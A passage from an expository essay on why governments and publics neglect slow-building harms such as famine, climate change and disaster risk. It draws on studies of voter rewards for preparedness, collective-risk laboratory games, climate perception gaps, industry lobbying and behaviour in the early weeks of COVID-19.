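The cycle is more a description than a testable theory, because Downs didn't say how long each stage should last, so almost any issue that gains and then loses attention will fit it. Attention also falls for good reasons, such as when people make progress on the problem or when something more urgent comes up, as COVID-19 did for people worried about the climate.

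### Famine and everyday hunger

In a related argument, the economist Amartya Sen claimed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers tell the government that people are starving, and elections give it a reason to care. China had neither a free press nor competitive elections in 1958–61, when a famine killed tens of millions of people. India has had no famine close to that scale since independence in 1947.

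The same system allows hunger to continue when it never becomes a famine. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths about every eight years as China had in its famine. Undernourished children die of measles or diarrhoea, a few in each village, and no week looks different from the one before. An opposition party would find it much harder to bring down a government over these deaths than over a famine.

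Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found some evidence that newspapers affect how governments respond to disasters. When they compared Indian states, governments responded more strongly to crop failures and floods where more people read newspapers.

Critics dispute the claim that functioning democracies do not have substantial famines. Some point to Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Defenders can reply that these were not substantial famines or not fully functioning democracies, but narrowing the definitions makes the claim less informative. Alex de Waal, who studies famine in Africa, argues that elections are not enough and that preventing famine depends on citizens treating protection from it as a right their rulers must honour. Democracies also tend to be richer, and wealth by itself prevents famine.

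The claim about everyday hunger also has exceptions. From 2001, Indian campaigners went to court over starvation in a country with overflowing grain stores, turning a chronic problem into a scandal with someone to blame and court hearings to follow. In 2013, parliament passed an act entitling about two-thirds of the population to subsidised grain.

Eisensee and Strömberg point out that famines are among the least newsworthy natural disasters on foreign television, compared with disasters such as volcanic eruptions. They and Sen can both be right, because Sen was comparing famine with everyday hunger in a country's own newspapers. Everyday hunger probably gets the least attention of all.

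### Votes for relief

Weak news coverage would matter less if voters rewarded politicians for preventing disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether they do, using the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

The researchers added up federal spending in nearly every county in the country over the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training. They checked whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, adjusting for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county and national swings. They also compared each county with itself over time, so that permanent differences between counties would not distort the result.

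Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 a person raised the vote for the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending produced no detectable increase.

Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent about $3 billion a year on disaster relief but only $195 million a year on preparedness. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents for every dollar of relief in 1988 to about one cent by the 2004 election. Relief also went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party.

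Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness saves about $15. They found that a county's disaster damage fell by 0.105% for each 1% increase in its preparedness spending over the previous two presidential terms. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so a 0.105% reduction saves about $49 million. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two terms cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 in a single term. Projects keep reducing damage in later terms, but they wear out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Assuming 6% annual wear and 4% interest, the savings over all future terms come to about $15 per dollar.

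The $15 figure is uncertain, since the margin of error on the 0.105% alone implies a range from about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average over past projects, and the next project may be worth less if the government funded the best ones first. The National Institute of Building Sciences later estimated savings of $6 for each dollar of federal mitigation grants. But $3 would still be an excellent return, so underspending on preparedness is probably a mistake even if $15 is too high.

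### Why might voters ignore preparedness?

Healy and Malhotra propose five mechanisms and were able to test some of them.

| Mechanism | The idea | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Collectiveness | Voters prefer money paid to them personally to shared goods such as levees | Only relief paid directly to individuals won votes |
| Observability | Voters don't notice preparedness, and the news shows rescues instead | Bigger projects won no more votes, but the researchers had no data on news coverage |
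| Temporal attribution | A project pays off after the president who funded it has left | Projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either |
| Counterfactual calculation | Nobody can see the damage that a project prevented | They did not test this |
| Shortsightedness | Voters care little about benefits that come later | Spending in the year before the election had about the same effect as spending over three years |

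The best-supported explanation is that preparedness benefits whole communities rather than individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as money to clear debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may therefore be responding to whether they get a cheque or a public service, rather than to whether the government acts before or after a disaster. There was too little data to test whether voters would reward preparedness paid to individuals, because only 0.4% of preparedness money took that form.

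The test of shortsightedness is weaker than it looks because it only compares how voters respond to recent and slightly older spending. Voters didn't favour the recent spending, but the test doesn't measure how they value a levee whose benefits are ten years away.

Successful prevention is likely to get little political credit because people don't see the damage it avoids. Suppose a storm would flood 500 houses in a town, and a new levee cuts that to 20. Residents see 20 flooded houses and may complain that the levee failed. If the mayor had built nothing and sent cheques to the 500 flooded families, all of them would know what the mayor had done for them.

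Prevention can even make people think the danger was never real. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded experts had exaggerated. Some countries that spent far less also had few problems, so the sceptics may be partly right, but nobody can know how much would have failed without the repairs.

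Some preparation does win support. Healy and Malhotra note that the government invested heavily in airport security after the September 11 attacks, and passengers see it every time they fly. In the late 1990s FEMA, the federal disaster agency, ran Project Impact, which gave selected communities up to $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote rose by 1.9 points more in those counties than elsewhere. This is only suggestive, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area, which had taken part. Supporters there credited the programme with limiting the damage.

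Relief can also fail to win votes. The federal government spent more than $94 billion on the Gulf Coast after Katrina, and the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Most of the news coverage had been about the botched rescue, and the money came later. When relief does win votes, some of the gain can last. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised its vote share in the affected areas by about 7 points that year, and about a quarter of that gain survived to the next election.

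### Voters who say they want prevention

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that researchers have blamed voters unfairly. Healy and Malhotra measured votes, but people may not reward a politician for a policy they like if they don't know about it. So Gilens and colleagues asked people directly, surveying 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023.

In 2021, 69% of survey respondents said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people who distrusted the government also chose prevention. Before the survey mentioned either idea, respondents wrote down what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% brought up prevention while 33% brought up relief. Arguments for the other side slightly reduced support for both prevention and relief, by about the same amount.

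The researchers then described an imaginary governor seeking re-election. Respondents learned either that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters, or that the governor had not increased disaster spending, to avoid doing so. Extra spending on prevention increased support for the governor about 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

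To check whether people voted this way in practice, they looked for state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. They found 12, of which legislatures had put 11 to voters at general elections. Voters passed 82% of those 11, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections. The sample is small, and campaigners often hold these votes soon after a disaster, when they are easier to win. Still, some of the measures were expensive, and voters had to accept the cost.

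Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino had reached a gloomier conclusion from similar data, and set out to explain why so many people oppose long-term investment. In their 2021 study, Americans divided $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief, and the typical person gave 48% to preparedness. More than 60% supported spending between $2 million and $14 million on a dam that would avoid $20 million of damage in a flood. Gilens and colleagues read the same numbers as broad support. Their reading is more convincing, since 48% is many times the share that the government actually spends on preparedness. Some opponents of the dam may also have been sensible, because a $14 million dam is a poor investment if a flood is unlikely.

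Bechtel and Mannino also found that people who had lived through disasters did not support preparedness more than others did, which casts doubt on the idea that a bad flood teaches voters the value of levees.

Gilens and colleagues suspect that prevention is held back because politicians misjudge what voters want. They cite a 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness. It also found that people wanted their states to spend about six times as much on both. Politicians who expect no credit for a new drainage system have little reason to publicise it, so voters may not hear about it.

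News coverage could break that circle. In another 2022 experiment, Megan Mullin and Katy Hansen told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had reported on an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase.

### Can both findings be right?

The simplest explanation for the studies' different results is that voters like prevention but don't know who provides it. Everyone in the survey learned exactly what the governor had done, but hardly any real voters know how much the federal government spent on flood control in their county. Preparedness spending was also only about $1 or $2 a person over three years, so voters had little to notice.

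But the survey also made prevention look better than it does in real life. Gilens and colleagues told people that prevention means spending "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that it will work. Real projects might fail, or protect against a flood that never comes. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty have argued that even sensible voters may distrust such spending, because before a disaster they can't tell a necessary project from a favour to a politician's friends, whereas the need for help afterwards is obvious.

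People can also like a policy without it deciding their vote. A family that received a relief cheque may remember it at the next election, while millions of people who mildly approve of levees vote based on the economy. In a ballot measure on a levee, people vote only on that question, which may be why prevention does well there.

An experiment in a real election could separate these explanations. Researchers could tell voters in randomly chosen districts, before polling day, what their representatives had spent on preparedness and what it was likely to save, then compare the results with those in other districts. If the information won the representatives votes, politicians could gain credit for prevention by advertising it, and better reporting would help. If it didn't, prevention would have to rely on arrangements that don't depend on voters rewarding it, such as a fixed share of every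 disaster budget or an agency with its own funding.

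## Is weak response a failure of cooperation?

Even a government that could win votes by preventing disasters has little reason to pay for prevention when most of the benefit goes to other countries. Some economists and political scientists think that people see the danger of slow-building catastrophes well enough, and that collective action problems like this one explain most of the neglect.

The economist Mancur Olson (not the Olson who wrote *Missing the Slow Train*) made the classic version of this argument in his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*. A self-interested member of a group will pay towards something that benefits everybody only if their own share of the benefit is worth more than they pay. In a small group, somebody's share may be big enough. If one of the ten households in the smoky valley ran a hotel and gained $120 from the cleaner air each new stove brought, it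 would replace its own stove and even buy stoves for its neighbours at $100 each.

In a large group, each member usually gets a tiny fraction of the benefit, and nobody notices who hasn't contributed. Mancur Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion, such as taxes, or private rewards for joining, such as the journals and insurance that professional associations offer. He also expected a few firms with a lot at stake to organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake, even if together those people have more to lose.

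Group size probably matters less than he thought. Each new stove is worth $20 to its buyer whether ten households breathe the cleaner air or ten thousand do. In laboratory games published in 1994, Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams changed the size of the group but kept the value of each contribution to its giver the same. Groups of 40 and 100 people gave at least as large a share of their money as groups of four and ten. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that villagers have often managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries by watching one another and punishing cheats. That works best when people can see who is taking too much, and exhaust fumes are harder to monitor than fishing.

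### Six players and a €120 target

Laboratory researchers can tell participants exactly how large a danger is and what it would cost to avoid it. If groups still fail to avoid it, ignorance of the danger can't be the reason. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues did this in 2008 with the collective-risk game.

In each group, six students started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held €120 at the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, the players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. They knew this probability from the start. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

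Each member's fair share of the target is €20. If nobody pays, each member has €40 left and a chance of losing it.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | What each player keeps if all pay a fair share | What each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk did nothing wrong by not paying €120 to remove it. A group that cares only about averages should pay at most €24 to avoid a 10% chance of losing €240. At 50%, the two options are equal on average, and a cautious person should prefer a certain €20 to a coin toss for €40, but nine of the ten groups still failed to raise the €120.

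The 90% groups are the best test of cooperation, because paying was clearly better for everyone than not paying. If the other five players pay €20 each, the sixth does best to pay €20 too, because a player who holds back can expect to keep only €4. But the sixth would do better still if the others paid €24 each and reached the target alone. The others might well agree to this, since they would each keep €16, still much more than €4. Every player therefore has a reason to hold back in the early rounds and see whether others will make up the difference. Half of these groups failed, most of them by a small margin.

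The game separates two reasons for a weak response that can lead to the same behavior. Students in the 10% groups didn't think the danger was worth the price of preventing it, while those in the 90% groups thought it was but took the risk of relying on others to pay. Milinski and colleagues recommended convincing people that they will very probably suffer personal losses if they don't act. This advice is about changing how people perceive risk, so perception is part of the explanation even in an experiment on cooperation.

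### A threshold nobody can locate

The students in Milinski's game knew that €120 would keep them safe, but nobody knows exactly how much warming would make an ice sheet collapse, or how many fish a fleet can take before the stock crashes. To find out how much this uncertainty matters, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten to play a different game, with instructions that didn't mention the climate.

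Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten group members, whoever had bought it. These payments represented the gradual benefits of cutting emissions. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member also lost €15.

In some groups the threshold was exactly 150 chips, or 15 per student. Those 15 chips cost a student €6. If the other nine have bought theirs, a student who buys none saves €6 but loses the €15, along with €0.75 in chip payments. A student who trusts the others to buy their share therefore has no financial reason to cheat. The students could make non-binding pledges before they paid, and eight of the ten groups reached the threshold. In each of the other two, one person bought far fewer chips than pledged.

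For other groups, the threshold was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200 chips, and a spinning wheel picked it after everyone had paid. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each member, or €0.20 including the payment each member receives per chip. An expensive chip costs €1 and brings the whole group €2, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips. But the buyer gets only €0.20 of that €2, so no student gains by buying an expensive chip.

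If everyone reasons this way and buys only the cheap chips, the group has 100 chips, too few to lower the risk at all. Each cheap chip then costs €0.10 and returns €0.05, so it isn't worth buying either. Each step makes sense for the individual, but the group ends up with no chips and is certain to suffer the loss.

Real students did better than this, but not well enough to avoid the loss. Groups facing the uncertain threshold bought 77 chips on average, compared with 151 when the threshold was known. Nine of these ten groups had no chance of escaping the loss. The tenth cut its risk to 93% and then lost when the wheel was spun.

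Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not do the same harm. When the penalty could be anything from €10 to €20 and the threshold was known, all ten groups succeeded. This suggests that people can act together to prevent a catastrophe even if scientists disagree on exactly how bad it would be, but that knowing the threshold helps a great deal.

The students who didn't know the threshold proposed a higher average target than those who did, 166 chips compared with 152, and pledged slightly more each. But 82% of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% of the students who knew the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate talks, where countries agreed to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to achieve it.

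### Would better warnings help?

If uncertainty is the obstacle, narrowing it should help. By the arithmetic above, buying an extra chip becomes worthwhile once the range of possible thresholds is smaller than about 16 chips. With a range of 30 chips, an extra chip lowers the risk by about 3 percentage points and is worth about €0.55 to its buyer, less than the €1 it costs. With a range of ten chips, it lowers the risk by 10 points and is worth €1.55.

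In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether cooperation changes around such a dividing line. No group avoided the loss when the range of uncertainty about the tipping point was 20 or 30 chips, but 40% of groups did when it was ten.

In those games the level of uncertainty never changed, whereas real warnings reach people who have already been uncertain for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore added a surprise warning to a ten-round game played by groups of six, in which each player had $40. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that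 it was between $108 and $132.

Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that stayed uncertain. The vague warning did not help (38%). The precise warning raised the chance to 61%, but with only ten groups of each kind, that improvement could be random. Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for about $120, which left a roughly even chance of disaster. Another $2 from each player would have made them completely safe, but only two of the ten groups contributed it.

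Many slow-building harms have no threshold. Every reduction in fine particles saves some lives, and there is no known level of pollution at which the harm suddenly becomes much worse. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared the two kinds of danger by running their chip game without a threshold. Buying 100 chips was then best for the group, and groups bought 49. When a catastrophe was added at an unknown point, groups bought 77, but the best number for the group was 200.

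The prospect of a sudden catastrophe raised students' contributions by more than half, which fits the idea that people take abrupt dangers more seriously, but they still fell far short of preventing it. Slow harms mostly resemble one of these two games, with either no threshold or an unknown one. A town that needs a levee of a certain height against a river flood is closer to the game with a known threshold, where cooperation usually worked. The difference comes from whether people know the threshold, not from how fast the harm arrives. Epidemics spread quickly, but in the first weeks officials may not know how much distancing would stop one.

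Students in these games play for a few euros, whereas countries differ in wealth, bargain for decades, and can punish one another. Members of the ozone treaty, for example, could restrict trade with outsiders. The games also give every player the same stake, so they leave out anyone who would profit from the catastrophe.

### Benefits that come later

Preventing slow-building harms usually requires people to give something up now for benefits that come later, often to someone else. *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) added this trade-off to the collective-risk game. Six players again had €40 each and needed to raise €120, which paid for advertisements about climate change. This time they kept whatever they didn't contribute, and each member of a successful group also earned a €45 bonus. A group that fell short had a 90% chance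 of losing the bonus.

According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), seven of ten groups succeeded when the bonus arrived the next day, and the average group raised €108. When it arrived seven weeks later, four of ten succeeded and the average was €83. In the last version, the researchers spent the bonus on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide and provide timber for future generations. None of the eleven groups succeeded, and the average was €57.

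The fall from seven successful groups to four could easily be chance. The result for the trees is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of delay. A player who pays a fair share in a successful cash group ends up with €65, and one in a group where nobody pays can expect €44.50. With the trees, the choice is between €20 in cash plus some trees and €40 in cash. The benefit comes later, but it also goes to strangers instead of the players, and it takes a form they may not value much. Testing delay alone would require paying the players themselves a bonus in thirty years, which no laboratory can do.

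Still, the trees are a fair model of climate change, where the people who pay and the people who benefit are mostly different. Jacquet and colleagues conclude that climate negotiations are unlikely to succeed while countries can gain in the short term only by not cooperating. One of them, Jochem Marotzke, suggested that people who make the effort should also profit from it soon, for example by exporting clean technology.

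### Giving after a typhoon and before the sea rises

These experiments involve strangers at European and Australian universities. In *Prosociality as response to slow- and fast-onset climate hazards*, Steimanis and Vollan (2022) studied people already affected by these hazards, with one study of survivors of a sudden disaster and another of people facing a slow one.

The first study took place in 14 coastal villages in the Philippines, three years after Typhoon Haiyan. Most of the 378 participants had suffered damage to their homes, and 94% said they had needed outside help. They played a game in groups of three, each starting with 200 pesos (about $4). A lottery would take all of one player's money, and before the draw each player decided how much they would give the loser.

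Before people decided how much to give an anonymous villager, interviewers asked some to describe their day so far, others to remember how villagers helped one another after Haiyan, and the rest to remember conflicts. People who described their day gave 22 pesos on average. Those asked about help gave about 6 pesos more, and those asked about conflicts gave about 4 pesos more. Only 35 of the 126 people asked about conflicts could describe any, so the question mostly failed to bring them to mind. Many insisted that everyone had helped.

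The second study covered 1,047 people in low-lying parts of the Solomon Islands, Bangladesh and Vietnam. Half watched a short video in which land washed away, salt water ruined harvests, and people described having to move. Participants then divided money between themselves and someone from their own community. Those who had seen the video gave 0.14 standard deviations more.

People who were certain they would have to leave gave slightly more than others, if anything, and the video made no further difference to how much they gave. The researchers had expected the video to make people more selfish. People cooperate partly because they expect to meet again, so someone who expects to move away has less to gain from helping the neighbours.

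This is decent evidence that a slow hazard can bring people together as a sudden one does, at least once someone prompts them to think about it. It can't show which kind has the larger effect, because the two studies used different games in different countries. The effects are also small, and the researchers measured them within minutes. In the Solomon Islands, the comparison group watched no video, so some of the difference may come from watching any video.

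Helping a neighbour is also an easier kind of cooperation than cutting emissions. Neighbours can return the favour, and the money stays in the village. When Steimanis and Vollan asked how people would adapt to half a metre of sea-level rise, 65% recommended building sea walls and 38% recommended moving away. A sea wall protects the people who build it, while a Solomon Islander who burns less fuel does almost nothing to protect the islands.

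### What people expect of one another

Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they think others will. If they underestimate others' willingness, they may hold back needlessly. The perception gap is the difference between actual support for an action and what people think that support is. The largest measurement of it comes from a 2024 article by the economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk.

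As part of the Gallup World Poll, researchers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of their compatriots would do the same, and the average guess was too low in every country. An even larger share, 89%, said their government should do more.

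Each extra percentage point in someone's guess about how many others were willing went with a 0.46-point higher chance that they were willing themselves. If the guesses caused the willingness, closing the 26-point gap would persuade about 12 more people in every hundred. But willingness probably affects the guesses too, since generous people tend to assume that others are generous.

People can say yes to a pollster without giving up any money. *Homo cooperans* (2026), by the same four researchers, reports a game with real incentives that 101,123 people played in the same 125 countries. According to The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026), players could take $100, or take $70 and trigger a $400 donation to climate action if a stranger from their own country made the same choice. Cooperating cost $30 whatever the stranger did. Even so, 69% cooperated, and they expected only 47% of others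 to.

This pessimism makes cooperation seem less worthwhile than it is. A player who trusts the average guess expects $30 to yield about $188 in donations, but the true figure is about $276. In Germany, 86% cooperated, while people expected fewer than 48% to, according to Daily Sabah's *We are more cooperative species than we think*.

The matching 69% figures are not fully independent, because both surveys come from the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022. SAFE (2026), a Frankfurt finance institute, notes this for the newer survey. Giving up $30 of a windfall once is also much easier than giving up 1% of income every month.

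### Does correcting the gap change anything?

One possible remedy is to correct people's mistaken beliefs about one another. In an earlier experiment by the same team, this made Americans more willing to donate to a climate charity, but newer tests are mostly discouraging.

Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) found in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* that 3,653 people in 11 countries underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Learning the real figures made people very slightly more willing to express their views (by about 0.05 standard deviations), but even that could be chance. It had little other effect. A German study described in the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* reached a similar conclusion.

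The psychologist Kevin Tiede and colleagues then compared what people say with what they do. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action*, describes their surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In one, 37% of participants said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but when given the chance a moment later, 4% did. Participants guessed fairly accurately that 34% of others would be willing to donate, but they also guessed that 23% would actually do so, almost six times the real share.

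In two further surveys, some people learned that 68% of others were willing to donate, and some learned that only 4% had donated. Compared with people who learned neither figure, the first group said they were more willing to donate, but neither group gave more or less.

Tiede's group thinks the perception gap is mostly an ordinary error of estimation. People underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones, much as they do with causes of death. That would explain why they underestimate support for popular policies and overestimate how many people follow demanding habits. If so, the gap is weak evidence about climate change in particular, and there is less reason to expect that correcting the estimates will bring out hidden support.

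A single sentence in a survey is a weak test of a social norm, which people normally learn by watching friends and neighbours for years. Tiede also warns that saying yes in principle is not quite the same decision as paying on the spot. But the surveys do show that the 69% figure is a poor forecast of how many people will pay. The perception gap may matter more among policymakers. The Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds* reports that people attending a UN environment meeting underestimated public support about as badly as everyone else does.

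### Winners and losers

Everyone in the valley gained from the new stoves, and everyone in the collective-risk game lost if the group failed, but real policies make some people worse off. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in a 2020 article, "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma", that climate inaction has more to do with conflict between winners and losers than with free-riding, or leaving the effort to others.

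Suppose one of the valley's ten households earns $300 selling firewood for the smoky stoves. If the council makes everyone switch, the other nine households gain $100 each. The seller also gains $100 but loses the $300 from firewood, and so ends up $200 worse off. The valley still gains $700. But the seller would spend almost $200 to stop the law, while each of the nine might leave it to someone else to speak at the council meeting, so by Mancur Olson's logic the seller could easily win.

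The nine could pay the seller $25 each, and all ten households would be better off than before. But the seller would have to trust them to pay after the law passed, and coal miners and oil firms have often doubted such promises.

Aklin and Mildenberger point out that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other governments do and of whether a treaty deals with free-riding. The United States abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to set binding limits on emissions, in 2001, but the European Union still opened its carbon market in 2005. If fear of free-riders were the main obstacle to climate policy, the withdrawal of the largest emitter at the time should have stopped the others from acting.

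Industry opposition is also easy to document. Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent lobbying the US Congress about climate legislation between 2000 and 2016, with fossil fuel, transport and utility firms greatly outspending environmental groups. Some firms lobbied for the main American climate bill of 2009–10, but Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying overall lowered its chance of passing by 13 percentage points. Their estimate is rough because they inferred from share prices which firms expected to gain or lose.

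In 2023 the political scientists Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg replied that a country acting regardless of what others do is not evidence against free-riding. They are right about the basic theory. Every household in the valley did better by keeping its old stove, whatever its neighbours did. A country that follows the same logic will make cuts that are in its own interest, such as those that also clean its own air, and ignore the rest of the world. Every country is cutting too little, as we would expect if countries were free-riding.

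Both accounts predict weak climate policy, so it helps to look at slow harms that stay within one country, where other governments can't free-ride. British factory inspectors documented the dangers of asbestos in 1930, but Britain didn't ban it until 1999. The workers and residents it killed were mostly British, and a single parliament could have stopped it. International free-riding can't explain the delay. An industry with a lot to lose and a disease that often takes thirty years or more to appear explain it fairly well.

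Conflict between winners and losers therefore seems to better explain why some governments act sooner than others, while free-riding seems to better explain why even the most committed governments do less about climate change than would be best for the world. The conflict may also be worse for slow-building harms than for sudden ones. Hardly anyone profits from earthquakes, but air pollution and warming are by-products of things people sell, and decades of gradual harm give those industries time to grow rich and hire lobbyists.

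### Changing people or changing rules

If lobbying and incentives are the main obstacles, the psychology of risk may be the wrong place to look for solutions. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made this argument in a 2022 article on what they call the "i-frame" and the "s-frame". Researchers using the i-frame treat a social problem as the result of individual choices and try to improve those choices, while those using the s-frame look at the system of rules, prices and institutions in which people choose.

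Chater and Loewenstein think researchers like themselves have spent too much effort on the i-frame, and that this has produced small results and suited companies that oppose regulation. Their best-known example is the personal carbon footprint, which the oil company BP popularised in the 2000s with an advertising campaign and an online calculator. The campaign invited people to think about their own emissions instead of the rules that govern oil companies.

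Some experimental evidence supports their claim that individual solutions draw support away from new rules. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein asked Americans whether they would support a carbon tax. People were less likely to support it if they could also choose a "nudge" that would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. The nudge seemed to offer a painless solution. When the researchers mentioned how little the nudge would achieve, offering it no longer reduced support for the tax.

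That was a choice on a questionnaire, and it doesn't show that a nudge has made any real tax lose its majority. Many of the researchers who replied to Chater and Loewenstein also objected that the two frames depend on each other. Governments need public support to pass a carbon tax and keep it, and psychologists can help identify which version people will accept. New rules also need people to campaign for them, and the message that did most to make Americans speak up in the 2025 tournament was about what people could achieve together.

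The critics and defenders disagree mostly about how researchers should divide their time, and the recent evidence on the perception gap supports Chater and Loewenstein. Telling people accurately about one another's views was easy, but it didn't change donations. Tiede told the University of Erfurt that the challenge may lie less in convincing people than in making climate-friendly behaviour easier. His group recommends subsidies, greater convenience and policies that people can see are fair, which only governments and firms can provide on a large scale.

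## What made societies mobilise against pandemics, and why did it not last?

In the spring of 2020, billions of people stopped going to work or school and seeing their friends. They gave up far more than the 1% of income that pollsters ask about in climate surveys, most of them within a few weeks. COVID-19 spread fast, but the governments that acted in March had known about it since January.

Wuhan announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. The Chinese government sealed off the city on 23 January, and a week later WHO declared an international emergency, the highest alert it could then give. Most governments outside East Asia did little beyond restricting travel, and an independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month. Exponential growth bias probably contributed to the delay, because most countries still had few cases. Italy locked down the whole country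 on 9 March, WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and most rich countries closed schools and banned gatherings within about two weeks.

In March 2020, Italians recorded video messages begging their selves of ten days earlier to stay at home (Hijazi, 2020, *The virus ignited action worldwide. Why warming hasn’t*). Other countries were a week or two behind Italy, so viewers there could see what was about to happen to them. The psychologist Hal Hershfield pointed out that people living in 2120 cannot send us a similar message about the climate.

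### Fear or orders?

People heard about deaths nearby, overwhelmed hospitals in Italy and foreign lockdowns at about the same time as their own governments told them to stay at home, so it is hard to tell what changed their behaviour. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the effect of legal orders from other influences. They used location data from about 45 million American phones to count visits to 2.25 million shops, restaurants and other businesses. Visits fell by 60% between the start of March and mid-April.

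Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points, and Goolsbee and Syverson attribute only about 7 of those points to stay-at-home orders and the rest to people's own choices. In a simple comparison, the orders appear to cut visits by about half, but officials tend to issue them when the virus is spreading, which also frightens people into staying at home. The economists therefore compared similar businesses in the same week and commuting area but on different sides of a state or county border. Moline in Illinois was under an order, for example, while Davenport, across the river in Iowa, never was, and people in both towns had presumably heard much the same news. In these comparisons, orders reduced visits by only about 7%.

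Other patterns also suggest that people stayed away because they feared infection. Visits began falling before most orders took effect. They fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths, and the busiest shops lost the largest share of their customers. When officials lifted the orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

The border comparison probably understates the effect of government action. If the order in Illinois also alarmed people in Iowa, visits would fall on both sides of the river, and the method would count that as private choice. *Private Precaution and Public Restrictions*, another US study of movement, reports that declarations of a state of emergency reduced visits to businesses, although they don't order anyone to stay at home. In most industries, it attributes more than three-quarters of the fall in visits to private choice. But it attributes 75% of the rise in people staying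 at home all day to regulation, and finds that school closures had a substantial effect. Orders therefore seem to have mattered less for shopping than for work and school.

Americans' movements changed sharply between 8 and 14 March, according to the same study. Fewer than 100 Americans were known to have died by then, many of them in one nursing home near Seattle, so local deaths can't explain the first change in most of the country. They may explain more of the later change. Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that rising local deaths would account for about half of the total fall in visits, if the pattern they found between neighbouring counties holds nationally.

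The best-known images of those weeks come from Bergamo, in northern Italy, where deaths in March were more than six times the usual number. On 18 March, army lorries carried coffins out of the city because its crematorium could not keep up. Photographs of the lorries can't have started the change in the United States, which was under way a week earlier, or the lockdowns in France and Spain, which also began before 18 March. Bergamo doctors' accounts of their wards had spread online since about 7 March and may have had more effect. But in the same week, WHO declared a pandemic, American basketball suspended its season and the actor Tom Hanks announced that he was infected, so nobody can isolate the effect of the news from Bergamo.

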